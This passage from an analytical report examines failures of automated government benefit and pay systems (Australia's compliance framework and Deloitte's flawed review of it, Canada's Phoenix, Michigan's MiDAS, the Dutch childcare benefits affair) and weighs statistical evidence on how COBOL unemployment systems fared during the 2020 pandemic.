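- Legal, policy and technical staff checked different parts of the system, and nobody was responsible for the whole.

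Much of this is what Storey would call intent debt. It is less clear that the department lost an understanding it once had, because Deloitte did not establish that anyone had ever had a complete map of how the code implemented the law.

DEWR had already acknowledged three "IT defects" that affected 1,326 people. Deloitte thought the term was misleading for two of them, because the code worked as intended and the design was wrong. The third arose while staff were repairing an earlier fault, and led to incorrect penalties for 73 people. Better software testing alone might have caught the third defect, but it would not have revealed the design errors behind the other two.

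Deloitte wrote that the oldest faults went undetected for more than five years. But the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported that DEWR's IT staff identified one in April 2020 and another in June 2021, and that the department released fixes in August and September 2023. If the Ombudsman is right, some people in the department knew about the faults for two or three years before it fixed them, so missing documentation does not explain the delay.

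### What the review could not establish

Deloitte concluded that it could not give assurance that the framework operated reliably and lawfully. DEWR therefore could not show that its system's decisions were right, though this does not mean that most were wrong.

Deloitte also argued against suspending the whole framework, on the grounds that the detected error rate was below 0.01%, compared with 5% to 6.5% for manual data processing. The comparison is weak. The figure appears to come from dividing the 1,326 people by all the cases processed over five years (about 38 million, at 640,000 a month), most of which were never close to incurring a penalty. It excludes the 964 people whose payments the system cancelled under the amended law. The error rate for that group was 100%, because nobody exercised the discretion in any of their cases. Deloitte also had little reason to trust a count of detected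 errors, because its review had found that the department could not check its decisions.

Some of the gaps came from the terms of the review. Deloitte did not assess whether individual decisions were legally valid. It had limited sight of older code and no access to live data, and it described its work as advisory rather than an audit under Australian auditing standards. DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to the independent assurance review* (2025) says the review also did not cover Services Australia's systems or human decision-making.

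That last exclusion affects Deloitte's finding that it received no record of any human decision. Services Australia's officers did decide whether people had reasonable excuses, but Deloitte was not examining their agency's systems. The Ombudsman, who investigated both agencies, provides stronger evidence that officers did not exercise the new discretion. The Antipoverty Centre, in *Second damning report in two weeks exposes government’s wilful negligence*, objected that the scope also excluded inconsistency in how providers suspended payments. Suspensions affect far more people than cancellations.

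### The errors in Deloitte's report

DEWR published the review on 14 August 2025. Eight days later, the *Australian Financial Review* reported that academics suspected Deloitte of using AI to write it, because some of its sources appeared not to exist. In a letter to the Department of Finance, Deloitte (2025) said that its staff had used generative AI for three tasks: analysing the code, a use DEWR had approved; shortening a summary of the court case that ended Robodebt; and completing and formatting citations. Staff had reviewed the output but missed some of the errors. The original report also contained a made-up quotation from a court judgment, according to the trade publication CFO Dive.

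The corrected version appeared on 3 October with more than a dozen errors removed, according to the news site Region. Deloitte refunded A$97,587 of its A$440,000 fee, about 22%, according to Finance officials' evidence to a Senate hearing, reported in The Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle*. In a letter of apology to DEWR's secretary, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The report's web page, DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), records a second round of corrections in February 2026.

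DEWR maintained that the report's substance and recommendations were unaffected. One critic quoted in Graphic Online's *Deloitte to pay money back after using AI to write $440,000 report* disagreed, arguing that if Deloitte could replace a false citation with different ones, the original claim had probably not rested on any particular source. This is a good reason to distrust what Deloitte's report says about legal scholarship and regulatory theory, but the findings about DEWR's own system rest mainly on the department's documents and code and on interviews with its staff.

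The code analysis is more of a concern, because Deloitte used AI there too and outsiders cannot easily check the result. The September 2025 version also says the Act changed from "must" to "may" in July 2021, about nine months before the amendment took effect, which is an awkward mistake in a study of whether software had kept up with the law. Even so, the Ombudsman supported the central finding by separately concluding that the system did not follow the amended Act. DEWR told him that neither the 2018 framework nor the 2022 changes had been sufficiently translated into its decisions and software, an admission it had little to gain from making if it was untrue.

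### Compensation and the return of penalties

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (December 2025) found that DEWR's compensation process was not fair or reasonable. The department was reviewing each case and paying only people who, in its view, would have kept their payments if an official had applied the law properly. Anyone with further losses, such as the cost of borrowing money, had to make a separate claim about events up to three years earlier. By 1 December, 604 people had received A$872,964, an average of about A$1,445 each. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, compared with 16% of people using the provider service.

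The number of unlawful cancellations may also be much higher than 964. The Ombudsman noted concerns about the rule on getting back in touch with a provider. He cited a *Guardian* article on an analysis that put the number of illegal cancellations above 300,000, but he did not assess that figure.

DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report* (2025) accepted the recommendations addressed to the department. The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026) reported that the government then announced A$44 million, largely for officials to consider each person's circumstances before reducing or cancelling a payment. Payment suspensions continued throughout, with a million in the previous year, according to the Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS, 2025).

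The secretary had promised not to resume reductions or cancellations until the department could clearly demonstrate that the process was lawful, according to DEWR's *Secretary statement on progress under the Targeted Compliance Framework Integrity Assurance program*. Brookes reported that officials were preparing to bring these penalties back in October 2026. To keep that promise, DEWR would need the evidence that Deloitte could not find in 2025.

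### How an audit finds drift

An inquiry into what people knew works well when someone noticed the problem, as government lawyers did before Robodebt began. At DEWR, an inquiry would have found almost no sign that anyone noticed the problem before September 2023. The closest is Services Australia's question about "must", but officials in both agencies then agreed by email that nothing needed to change, which would probably have reassured an investigator.

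An auditor can find such a mismatch even if nobody has noticed it, because the law and the code are both written down. What the auditor needs is a way to get from one to the other. Deloitte recommended that DEWR create a traceability register for this purpose. An entry for the cancellation rule might look like this:

- **Law:** section 42AF(2), under which an official may cancel the payment.
- **Policy:** the relevant passage of the government's Social Security Guide.
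- **Business rule:** cancel after a third failure without a reasonable excuse.
- **Code:** the part of the program that runs when an officer records the failure.
- **Last checked against the law:** the date and the name of the person who checked.

Staff who looked up section 42AF(2) in such a register after the amendment could have seen that the software went straight from a recorded failure to a cancellation.

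The method still depends on someone reading the law correctly. If DEWR's policy staff had filled in the register in 2022, they might have marked the rule as compliant, because they believed the amendment changed nothing in practice. A lawyer who knew about the automation would have been a better choice for the task. An auditor also cannot tell from code why officials took ten months to act on a warning. The Ombudsman could investigate that only by questioning the agencies and reading their correspondence.

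## Case reports from Canada, Michigan and the Netherlands

The Horizon and Australian cases contain little clear evidence that an institution lost an understanding it once had. Canada's government did lose such an understanding when it cut the jobs of experienced pay staff just before launching the software meant to do much of their work. Michigan's unemployment agency may have done something similar with the people who judged fraud. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, officials could see what the rules were doing to families, but the rules stayed in force for years.

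### Canada's Phoenix pay system

In 2009 the Canadian government set out to replace a 40-year-old system that paid 290,000 employees. It ran two projects at once. One moved the pay work of 46 departments and agencies to a new centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick. The other gave all 101 departments and agencies Phoenix, a customised commercial pay system.

Until then, pay advisers had worked inside each department, entering changes such as promotions and correcting errors. They dealt with more than 80,000 pay rules, according to the Auditor General of Canada's *Phoenix Pay Problems* (2017). By early 2016 the government had eliminated about 1,200 adviser positions in the 46 departments and created 460 in Miramichi. Many experienced advisers chose not to move.

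The consulting firm Goss Gilroy later interviewed people across the public service for the government. *Lessons Learned from the Transformation of Pay Administration Initiative*, the firm's report, states that most of them admitted hardly anyone except the advisers had understood how complicated the work was. A new adviser can take several years to learn the work. The government cut the old advisers' positions without first setting up a formal way for them to pass on what they knew, and some executives reportedly dismissed concerns by saying the project was just "replacing a giant calculator".

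The damage was visible before the new software arrived. In the old departmental offices, each adviser had handled the files of 184 employees on average. Public Services and Procurement Canada, the department in charge, expected 200 after centralisation and 400 once Phoenix was running. By July 2015 it knew that advisers in Miramichi were managing about 150, according to the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018). At that rate, the 460 advisers there could handle 69,000 files. They already had 92,000, and the department was about to send them another 92,000. Outstanding pay requests rose from 41,774 in January 2015 to 95,589 a year later, all under the old system, although some of the increase came from departments that were still joining the centre.

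The department also cut back the software. In 2012 IBM, which was building Phoenix, priced it at C$274 million against an approved budget of C$155 million. The three executives running the project removed or deferred more than 100 functions rather than ask for more money. One was the processing of retroactive pay, which a government needs whenever someone fills in for a manager and the paperwork arrives late. Auditors later checked 111 of the 984 functions that should have been ready at launch. Thirty were missing, and a fifth of the other 81 had failed their tests and were never retested. The advisers had to do whatever the software could not, but the plan for how many to employ never changed.

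The executives cancelled a pilot in June 2015 because of major defects. In January 2016, 14 departments and agencies raised significant concerns. On 11 February the consulting firm Gartner reported a critical risk that Phoenix would not pay people accurately and on time, and recommended starting with a few simple departments while keeping the old system running. A week later the executives told their Deputy Minister, the department's most senior official, that everything was ready. He had no other source of information about the project. The first 34 departments switched to Phoenix on 24 February.

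By that point it would have been hard to stop, because the department had cut the advisers it would have needed if it had decided to wait. Their layoff notices took effect on 1 April, and a further delay would have broken the terms the government had agreed with their unions. Officials also told a meeting of deputy ministers that there was not enough money or staff to keep the old system going.

Employees noticed the errors immediately. The department took four months to recognise that the problems were serious and about another year to understand them better. At first it mostly blamed staff for entering information wrongly or late. It did not start analysing Phoenix's roughly 200 custom programs until March 2017, and had finished analysing six by the end of June. In a sample of employees, 51% had an error in their pay of 19 April 2017.

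Phoenix therefore involved a real loss of knowledge, and in its summary of the lessons in the *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay*, the Government of Canada concedes that it "reduced capacity too early". The executives also failed to use knowledge they had. They had a summary of test results that listed major unresolved defects, but the Auditor General wrote that they "did not understand the importance of warnings".

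The Auditor General of Canada's *Modernizing the Pay System* (2026) gives a preliminary cost of more than C$4.2 billion for the replacement, a commercial product called Dayforce. This figure leaves out important costs of moving departments over. The first three organisations are due to switch in 2027–28, according to Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026), and Global News (2026) reported a target of March 2031 for the rest. That target is about three years earlier than the department had planned before January 2026.

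One of the main lessons of Phoenix was to simplify the pay rules before changing the software. By September 2025 the government had proposed to the unions only one of the simplifications it identified in 2022, and had reached agreement on none. Dayforce will need custom extensions to handle the old rules, though the department plans nine, compared with hundreds of customisations in Phoenix.

Counting the backlog is still difficult. Auditors found 233,653 overdue transactions on 30 September 2025, while the department's dashboard had shown about 186,000 six days earlier. The dashboard's count may be lower because it includes only transactions that are ready to process. It had fallen to 132,000 by late March 2026, and 92,000 of those transactions were more than a year old.

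The government has been testing Dayforce by comparing its results with Phoenix's for the same employees and pay periods, according to the Government of Canada's *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay* (2025). This is better preparation than Phoenix had. But the department puts the accuracy of pay under Phoenix at 98.4%, so the two systems could agree on a wrong amount. To find such errors, someone has to work out the right pay independently, as the old advisers could.

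### Michigan's MiDAS fraud system

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency came out of the 2008 recession in debt, and in 2010 it owed the federal government $3.8 billion, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024). The state's auditor had also found that the agency might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for more than three years. The agency hired private firms to build the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to check eligibility and detect fraud.

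People accused by MiDAS explained how it worked in a federal lawsuit, *Cahoo v SAS Analytics*, which reached an appeals court in 2019. On their account, it inferred fraud like this:

1. It compared a person's claim with the wages their employer had reported, and flagged any mismatch.
2. If the employer had reported a total for the quarter, it could spread that total evenly over the weeks.
3. It sent a questionnaire to the person's online account, asking, for example, whether they had intentionally given false information.
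4. If the person did not answer within ten days, it made a finding of fraud. The agency then demanded the money back, with a penalty of up to four times the amount.

The second step is the income averaging that Robodebt later used, applied to quarters instead of years. MiDAS went further by treating a failure to respond as evidence of intent, which fraud requires. Some of the cases it reopened dated back to 2007, Government Technology reported, and people who had found work years earlier had little reason to check an old benefits account.

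The agency laid off about 400 people, roughly a third of its staff, around the time it introduced MiDAS. Steve Gray, a law professor who represented unemployed workers, told Michigan Public (2015) that the system had replaced human adjudicators. Bridge Michigan described MiDAS as designed to run without human oversight, and it did so from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015.

MiDAS and the agency flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, and a state review of some of them found that 93% of the findings were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The 93% applies only to the fraud accusations reviewed, though it is often quoted as the error rate of the whole system. The agency acknowledged that it had falsely accused about 20,000 people while MiDAS was running alone. Carr puts the total at about 40,000. Staff were involved at some stage in another 28,000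 or so findings, which had a lower but still significant error rate, so having a person somewhere in the process was not much of a safeguard.

A state audit in February 2016 had already found that fraud findings were upheld in only 8% of appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). People who appeal are more likely to be innocent than people who don't, so this figure alone could not show how often MiDAS was wrong, but it should still have alarmed the agency. Many people missed the deadline to appeal because the agency had not properly notified them, which also deprived the agency of evidence about its own mistakes.

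Appeals, lawyers and local reporters exposed the problem. In the autumn of 2015, the agency said that employees would start double-checking MiDAS's findings, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). The unsupervised accusations had lasted 22 months, and the 93% figure became public more than three years after they began.

A class action brought in 2015, *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency*, took much longer. The claimants alleged that the agency had violated their right to due process under the state constitution. In 2022 a divided Michigan Supreme Court held that people can usually sue the state for damages over such violations, as the ACLU of Michigan's *State Constitutional Violations by Unemployment Agency* explains. In January 2024 another court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people.

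Lawyers for the accused discovered that neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence for the fraud findings. This suggests that nobody there had ever known the grounds for individual accusations, because the software based them only on a mismatch and a missing reply. It is harder to tell whether the agency also lost expertise it once had. Its adjudicators had presumably known how to distinguish a liar from someone whose employer reported wages by the quarter, but no public document shows how well they did it, and because of the settlement, no trial established what managers knew. Gray later ran the agency and resigned in 2020. Julia Dale, his second successor, was calling MiDAS "antiquated" by late 2023. Dale (2023) wrote that its $78 million replacement would give the agency easier access to its own data.

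### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Working parents in the Netherlands can claim a benefit towards the cost of childcare. The benefits office of the Dutch tax authority paid it in advance, based on parents' estimates of their income and hours of care. It settled the final amount after the year ended, so a mistake could leave parents in debt.

One of the two ways the office chose whom to check was a statistical model, which gave applications a risk score from 2013. Staff reviewed those with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the system gave reviewers no explanation of why an application had scored highly. The Dutch Data Protection Authority had found in 2020 that one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and that this was unlawful and discriminatory.

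The second method was to investigate whole childcare agencies. After a 2013 scandal over Bulgarian gangs that had claimed Dutch benefits, ministers and parliament demanded a tougher approach to fraud. The office set up a team to look for agencies that helped parents cheat. In 2014 the office stopped payments to more than 200 families who used one childminding agency in Eindhoven, treating all of them as suspects.

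What ruined people was the size of the debts. Parents had to pay part of the cost of childcare themselves, and the office read the law to mean that a parent who could not prove they had paid their full share was entitled to nothing. Suppose a mother's childcare cost €12,000 for the year. The benefit covered €10,000, and she could prove that she had paid €1,500 of her €2,000 share:

| | Benefit she keeps | Debt |
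|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing recovery | €0 | €10,000 |
| Benefit in proportion to the costs she can prove (€11,500 of €12,000) | €9,583 | €417 |

The office also classed many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which barred them from an ordinary payment plan. The Council of State, the country's highest court for most disputes with the government, upheld the all-or-nothing reading of the law for years. In October 2019 it ruled instead that the office could award benefit in proportion, although the law's wording on this point had not changed. The court later admitted that it had kept to the strict reading for too long.

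Officials inside the office had already warned of the harm. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, one of its legal advisers, concluded in a memo about the Eindhoven case that the office had acted reprehensibly and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not follow the advice, and the memo became public only in October 2020. The National Ombudsman reached a similar conclusion in an August 2017 report, calling the treatment of the families disproportionately harsh. The families' lawyer, Eva González Pérez, had been pressing the case since 2014. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws then spent years extracting documents.

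A parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials in public and published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), in December 2020. The report concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed the tax authority, ministers, the administrative courts and parliament, which had passed the law. The government resigned in January 2021. A fuller parliamentary inquiry published *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law") in February 2024. It found that all three branches of the state had failed and warned that such a failure could happen again.

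Missing records explain more of this than the loss of experienced staff. Courts did not always receive the office's complete files, and some parents who asked for their own files in 2019 got pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out. The tax authority lost many experienced people through a badly designed redundancy scheme in 2016, but the harsh recoveries were well established by then, so those departures explain little.

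The Dutch office understood how it recovered benefits but did not act on that knowledge. Anyone who handled the debts could see that a small gap in someone's receipts led to a demand for the whole year's benefit. By contrast, the reviewers never knew the reasons for the risk scores. Clearer scores would not have reduced any of the debts, though, and the rule that set them was published in the law reports.

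### The cases compared

| | Phoenix | MiDAS | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known beforehand | Major defects; advisers already overloaded | Little on the public record | The effect of all-or-nothing recovery |
| People or records removed | About 1,200 adviser positions, with no formal handover | Human adjudicators; about a third of staff | Courts and parents received incomplete files |
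| First revealed by | Employees with wrong pay | Appeals, lawyers and local reporters | Families and their lawyer, then the Ombudsman |
| Time taken | Four months to recognise, about a year more to understand | 22 months to stop unsupervised accusations | Three years from the Eindhoven stops to the Ombudsman's report, five to the court's reversal |
| Kind of failure | Lost; also held but not used | Never held; probably also lost | Held but not used; never held for the risk scores |

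In all three cases, the people affected noticed the errors first. Phoenix's errors came to light fastest, probably because government employees know what their pay should be and have unions, whereas someone accused of fraud over a claim from 2007 has neither advantage.

### How far to trust case reports

Governments order inquiries into disasters, and would rarely order one into an agency that maintained its systems well or regained an understanding it had lost. This makes it easy to mistake a common practice for a cause. Suppose 10 of 100 large software replacements fail badly, and 8 of those 10 had cut experienced staff before launch. If 72 of the other 90 had also cut staff, the rate is 80% in both groups, so the cuts don't help predict failure.

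Case reports tend to compare one failure with another. Carr compares Michigan with Rhode Island, Arkansas and Idaho, which also had trouble with automated systems. The Auditor General's example of good practice in 2017 was Queensland Health, an Australian service that had needed to rescue its own payroll.

Hindsight is a second problem. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know how an event turned out judge that outcome to have been more likely and believe they would have seen it coming. An auditor who knows that Phoenix failed will pick out the 14 worried departments from the 101. Gartner's report is better evidence because Gartner identified the central risk before the launch. But nobody has counted how many large projects receive a warning like Gartner's and then work well enough.

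Witnesses' incentives also shape the record. A senior official who says "I was never told" is in less trouble than one who was told and did nothing, so testimony will tend to suggest that nobody knew about problems that people in fact ignored. Junior staff have the opposite incentive, to remember their warnings as firmer than they were. Documents from the time are the best protection against both. The Auditor General's 2018 findings about the Phoenix executives are strong partly because auditors read the emails of ten senior officials. Goss Gilroy relied mainly on interviews and workshops held a year or more after the launch, so the "giant calculator" remark is hearsay, though the figures on adviser workloads support the same point. In the Dutch case, Palmen's memo shows that at least one person in the office had seen the problem.

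A fair comparison group for Phoenix would be other organisations that replaced payroll systems of similar size and complexity. Researchers would select them from a list of projects before looking at the results, then record the same facts about each, such as how many experienced staff left, what testing found and who objected. For MiDAS, the natural group is every state that automated its fraud checks in the same years, including those that received no news coverage.

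Canada came close to having such a comparison group by accident. The 55 departments and agencies outside the Miramichi centre kept their 800 or so advisers and got the same software. Pay errors rose across all departments, and both of the departments in this group that auditors examined had significant difficulties, so the software did harm even where the advisers stayed. How much worse things were without the advisers is unknown, because nobody had comparable figures on outstanding requests for the 55. The groups also differed from the start, since the government had centralised the departments that shared its standard human resources system.

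Dayforce, unusually, has been audited before anyone knows whether it will work. In March 2026 the Auditor General concluded that officials were managing the project in a way that could deliver accurate pay and value for money, but she criticised the backlog and the slow work on pay rules, and warned about risks from the shortened schedule. If Dayforce fails, investigators will be able to see which problems looked serious in advance. The audit will also be useful if the project succeeds, because it documents several of the warning signs that now seem obvious in Phoenix.

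## Statistical and audit evidence on COBOL benefits systems

In spring 2020, the pandemic strained every US state's unemployment insurance system at once. Some systems were modern and others had run on COBOL for decades, so researchers could compare the two groups. The comparison included states that did well, whereas inquiries reveal little about institutions that coped because they follow failures.

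### How a COBOL benefits system works

Each state runs its own unemployment programme within federal rules. In an old system, a mainframe (a large central computer) typically does much of the work overnight, in a batch. During the day, clerks and a website collect claims in a file. After the office closes, a series of programs runs in a fixed order:

1. One program sorts the claims and rejects those with missing or impossible entries.
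2. Another looks up the wages that employers have reported for each person.
3. The next applies the eligibility rules and calculates the payment.
4. The last few write the payment file for the bank, print letters and list the claims that staff must handle themselves.

Each program reads each item from a fixed position in the file it receives. Suppose the designers left three digits for the weekly payment, because no benefit came near $999. *COBOLing Together UI Benefits* (Navarrete, 2026), a study by an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, reports that New Jersey's maximum in early 2020 was $713 a week. The $600 that Congress added that March raised it to $1,313, which needs a fourth digit. Every later program that reads the field would have to change, and if a programmer missed one, it might send out letters that list the payment as $313.

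Old assumptions about the law are harder to find than short fields. To take an invented example, a program from the 1970s might contain the line `IF BASE-WAGES = ZERO PERFORM REJECT-CLAIM`. COBOL's designers wanted it to resemble English, and a newcomer can work out that this line rejects anyone with no recorded wages. But the line doesn't show whether the rule came from a statute, a manager's request or somebody's guess. The rule was sensible when only employees could claim. In March 2020 Congress extended benefits to self-employed people, who have no employer to report their wages, and the line would reject them. A programmer would have to find every place in the code that relied on the old assumption.

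Wisconsin's system had about 8.6 million lines of code in 2020, after some 50 years of updates and extensions.

### How states ran short of maintainers

Federal funding for running these programmes depends partly on the number of claims, so it falls when unemployment is low. It dropped from about $3.2 billion in 2010 to $2.5 billion in 2019, or 32% after inflation, according to GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2023). States therefore had less money for maintenance when claims were low and they had the most time to do it.

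GAO examined eight states' attempts to modernise. Officials in two of them said that staff who knew the old systems might retire and would be hard to replace. Another state lacked proper documentation of its earlier modernisation. GAO's Carol Harris said in a podcast interview, *Unemployment Insurance Delays Caused by Old Computer IT* (2023), that people prefer a system they know, decades go by, and eventually the people who could maintain the code "just aren't there anymore".

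In April 2020, New Jersey's governor appealed for COBOL programmers. About 3,000 people applied to help with the surge in claims, and the state soon called itself "sufficiently staffed on COBOL needs", according to Michigan Public's *'COBOL Cowboys' Aim To Rescue Sluggish State Unemployment Systems*. But a volunteer who knows COBOL does not know New Jersey's benefit rules or why its programmers coded them as they did. Naur thought a team carries that knowledge. The appeal is good evidence that the state was short of programmers, but much weaker evidence of how well its remaining staff understood the system.

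### What auditors found in 2020

Harris said that one state's claims rose from about 28,000 in the month before the pandemic to 577,000 in its first month. On 27 March, while the claims were still rising, Congress passed the CARES Act, which created three new unemployment programmes.

The Department of Labor's inspector general later measured how long states took to make their first payments. The figures in Department of Labor OIG's *COVID-19* (2021) include a comparison between states that had finished modernising their systems and states that were still planning to:

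| Programme | What it added | Average days from the law to the first payment | Lead of modernised states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic Unemployment Assistance | Benefits for people not normally eligible, such as the self-employed | 38 | 8 days |
| Pandemic Emergency Unemployment Compensation | Up to 13 more weeks for people whose benefits had run out | 50 | 15 days |
| Federal Pandemic Unemployment Compensation | A flat $600 a week on top of other benefits | 25 | None |

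The pattern fits the idea that old systems are harder to change than to operate. The first two programmes required new rules about who could claim and for how long, and states with modern systems introduced them sooner. The flat $600 payment required no new decisions about individual claimants, and states with modern systems did not introduce it any sooner. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the auditors did not adjust for other differences between the states, and a state could add the $600 only to a benefit it was already paying.

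A senior adviser to the Speaker of the House told Navarrete that many of the people drafting the law would have preferred to replace a larger share of each worker's lost wages. They knew that reprogramming the states' old systems to do this would cause long delays, so they gave everyone the same $600. As a result, most recipients got more in benefits than they had earned at work.

The Department of Labor normally expects states to pay 87% of new claimants within 21 days, or within 14 days in states that make people wait a week before they qualify. The auditors applied the 21-day test to the new benefit for the self-employed in 12 states. Nine failed, and the auditors could not test the other three because those states supplied no data or data in an unusable format. Of 50 states and territories that responded, 20 had not done all the required checks for mistakes against other records, such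 as employers' reports of new hires. Four of the 12 states said their systems did not allow them to finish finding and recovering overpayments.

The Department of Labor OIG also blamed staff shortages and late, unclear federal guidance. Before the CARES Act, the 12 states employed an average of 816 full-time-equivalent staff on unemployment insurance. By the end of July they had 1,539, plus 1,444 contractors. They still could not keep up, and would have been short of staff even if they had fully understood their software.

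### How Navarrete compared the states

Navarrete wanted to know whether old systems did measurable economic harm. He could not observe how well each state had maintained its software, so he used COBOL as a proxy. In 2020, 28 of the 50 states still ran their benefit systems on it. He classified 26 states from news articles, which is a possible weakness, because reporters that year were most likely to write about COBOL in states that were having trouble. But his results hold up under the state workforce agencies' own classification of antiquated systems, which differs from his only for Alabama and Nebraska.

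He measured the outcome by card purchases, using daily data for each state that cover about 10% of US credit and debit card spending. He divided each day's spending by spending at the same time in 2019, then compared that ratio with the ratio for January 2020. Suppose a state's spending was 5% higher than a year earlier in January 2020, but only 73.5% of the previous year's level in mid-April. Dividing 0.735 by 1.05 gives 0.70, so spending had fallen 30% since January after adjusting for the season.

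His method, two-way fixed effects, compares changes instead of levels. If spending in COBOL states went from 1% above its January level before the emergency to 11% below it afterwards, it fell by 12 points. If spending in the other states went from 1% above to 7% below, it fell by 8. The estimated effect of having a COBOL system would be the difference, 4 points. To do this for 50 states over 335 days, Navarrete fitted an equation that in simplified form is:

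spending = state effect + day effect + β × (COBOL state, from 13 March 2020) + other controls + error

The state effect removes permanent differences between states, such as wealth, and the day effect removes anything that hit the whole country on one day, such as a national announcement. β then measures the extra fall in spending in COBOL states after the emergency began. It can be read as the effect of old systems only if, without the surge in claims and the new rules, spending in the two groups would have moved in parallel after allowing for the other controls.

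The obvious threat to that assumption is politics. COBOL states leaned more Democratic, and phone location data show that their residents stayed at home more, which would have cut spending even if every benefit had arrived on time. Navarrete therefore controlled for each state's Republican vote in 2016, and then added more controls:

| Controls, added one after another | Extra fall in spending in COBOL states (percentage points) |
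|---|---|
| State and day effects only | 4.1 |
| Republican vote in 2016 | 2.8 |
| Covid cases and deaths | 2.8 |
| Five state characteristics, including poverty, education and the generosity of benefits | 2.6 |
| Unemployment rate | 2.4 |

He prefers the estimate of 2.8 points. Its standard error is 1.3 points, which implies a 95% range of about 0.2 to 5.4. The gap opened in early April, widened to 4.4 points in the eleventh week and was still 2.4 points at the end of the year.

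### How well the result survives checking

When Navarrete controlled for the vote, the original gap shrank by nearly a third. The vote only roughly measures how cautious people were, so a better measure might have shrunk the gap further. Controlling for the governor's party instead, or for both, gave estimates between 2.0 and 3.0 points.

He also tried a synthetic control method, which compares each COBOL state with a combination of the most similar states without COBOL, and found larger gaps, of 3.7 to 4.8 points. But the comparison states still voted four to five points more Republican than the COBOL states, so these results probably partly reflect political differences that the main estimate removes.

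In another check, he assigned the COBOL label to 28 states at random, 1,000 times. The real gap was significant at the 10% level, meaning that random assignment would produce a gap at least as large at most 10% of the time. A much stronger result is hard to get with only 50 states.

Other pandemic aid does not seem to explain the gap, because the two groups of states received similar amounts per person in business loans, stimulus cheques and food assistance. Navarrete expected no clear gap among the richest quarter of consumers, who were least likely to lose their jobs, and found none. But the poorest quarter showed no clear gap either, and the gap was largest among people with middle incomes. He suggests that the estimate for the poorest group may be too imprecise to show a gap, or that people who badly needed the money may have persisted until they got it.

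His main explanation for the gap is that benefits arrived late. After the emergency began, the share of claims paid more than 70 days late rose by 2.1 percentage points more in COBOL states than in other states, or by up to 4.0 points more with all the controls. These estimates are probably less precise than they look, because he clustered the standard errors by month, although the software differs by state. But most of the increase in delays happened whether or not a state had modernised. Before the pandemic, fewer than 2.5% of claims in either group were that late, and in each of the last six months of 2020 the share was above 15% in both.

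The delays also look too small to account for the fall in spending. Navarrete cites an estimate by Peter Ganong and colleagues that the entire $600 supplement raised total US spending by 2.7%. Card purchases make up roughly half of consumer spending, so a gap of 2.8 points in card spending equals about 1.4% of the total. That is about half the supplement's effect, from a problem that made only a few more claims in every hundred very late. The comparison is rough, since people with delayed claims were also waiting for their ordinary benefits, and each lost purchase reduces someone else's income. The official data also omit the time people spent trying to file a claim, and everyone who gave up. Navarrete estimates that 4.5 million more people gave up in COBOL states, but the effect disappears once he controls for how generous each state's benefits were. Either the records omit most of the harm,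 or part of the spending gap has another cause.

### The change in the cost estimate

*COBOLing Together UI Benefits* (Navarrete 2024) estimated the loss of economic output at $105 billion or more. The May 2026 draft of the paper lowers that estimate to at least $40 billion. Both versions estimate a spending gap of 2.8 points, but the 2024 version applies it from mid-March to the end of December, while the 2026 draft applies it only from April to July, when the $600 supplement was available. The 2024 abstract also described the method as measuring a "causal impact", a phrase missing from the 2026 abstract.

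Both versions argue that modernising would have cost far less than the $40 billion in losses. Wisconsin signed a contract worth up to $16.5 million, and at that price all 28 states could have modernised for under $500 million. That figure is probably too low. The two states in GAO's sample that had finished spent $32 million and $90 million, which would come to between $0.9 billion and $2.5 billion for 28 states. Michigan Public reported that a former head of California's IT department put the price of replacing such systems at $300 million to $400 million each, which would come to around $10 billion for 28 states. Even that is well below $40 billion, though a state would pay for the new system out of its budget, while the losses fell on its whole economy.

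### Neglect or the language

People who work with COBOL often object when the language is blamed. Ed Toner, Nebraska's chief information officer, argued in *Legacy Attitudes* that states had failed to maintain their systems for decades and then blamed the technology. He said that a system in any language becomes "legacy" when people add untested and undocumented code to it, and that small improvements then cause major disruption. He also thought that many modernisation projects had failed because nobody first documented the problem they were supposed to solve.

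Bill Hinshaw, who runs a group of veteran programmers called COBOL Cowboys, was in contact with New Jersey at the start of the crisis. He said the state's mainframe had processed every claim that reached it, but the website in front of it had failed under the load, according to Communications of the ACM's *COBOL Programmers are Back In Demand. Seriously*. This is plausible, because state agency representatives told GAO that relatively few states had tested their systems with large volumes of claims. An overloaded website is a capacity problem, which a state could have even if it understood its payment rules.

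These witnesses have interests of their own, since Toner was defending how his state manages technology and Hinshaw sells COBOL expertise. Neither compared one state with another. Their view conflicts with Navarrete's less than it seems to, because he accepts that COBOL can do the same tasks as newer languages and uses it only as a sign that a state had not modernised. If the states that kept COBOL also neglected their websites, testing and records, his estimate includes the effects of that neglect.

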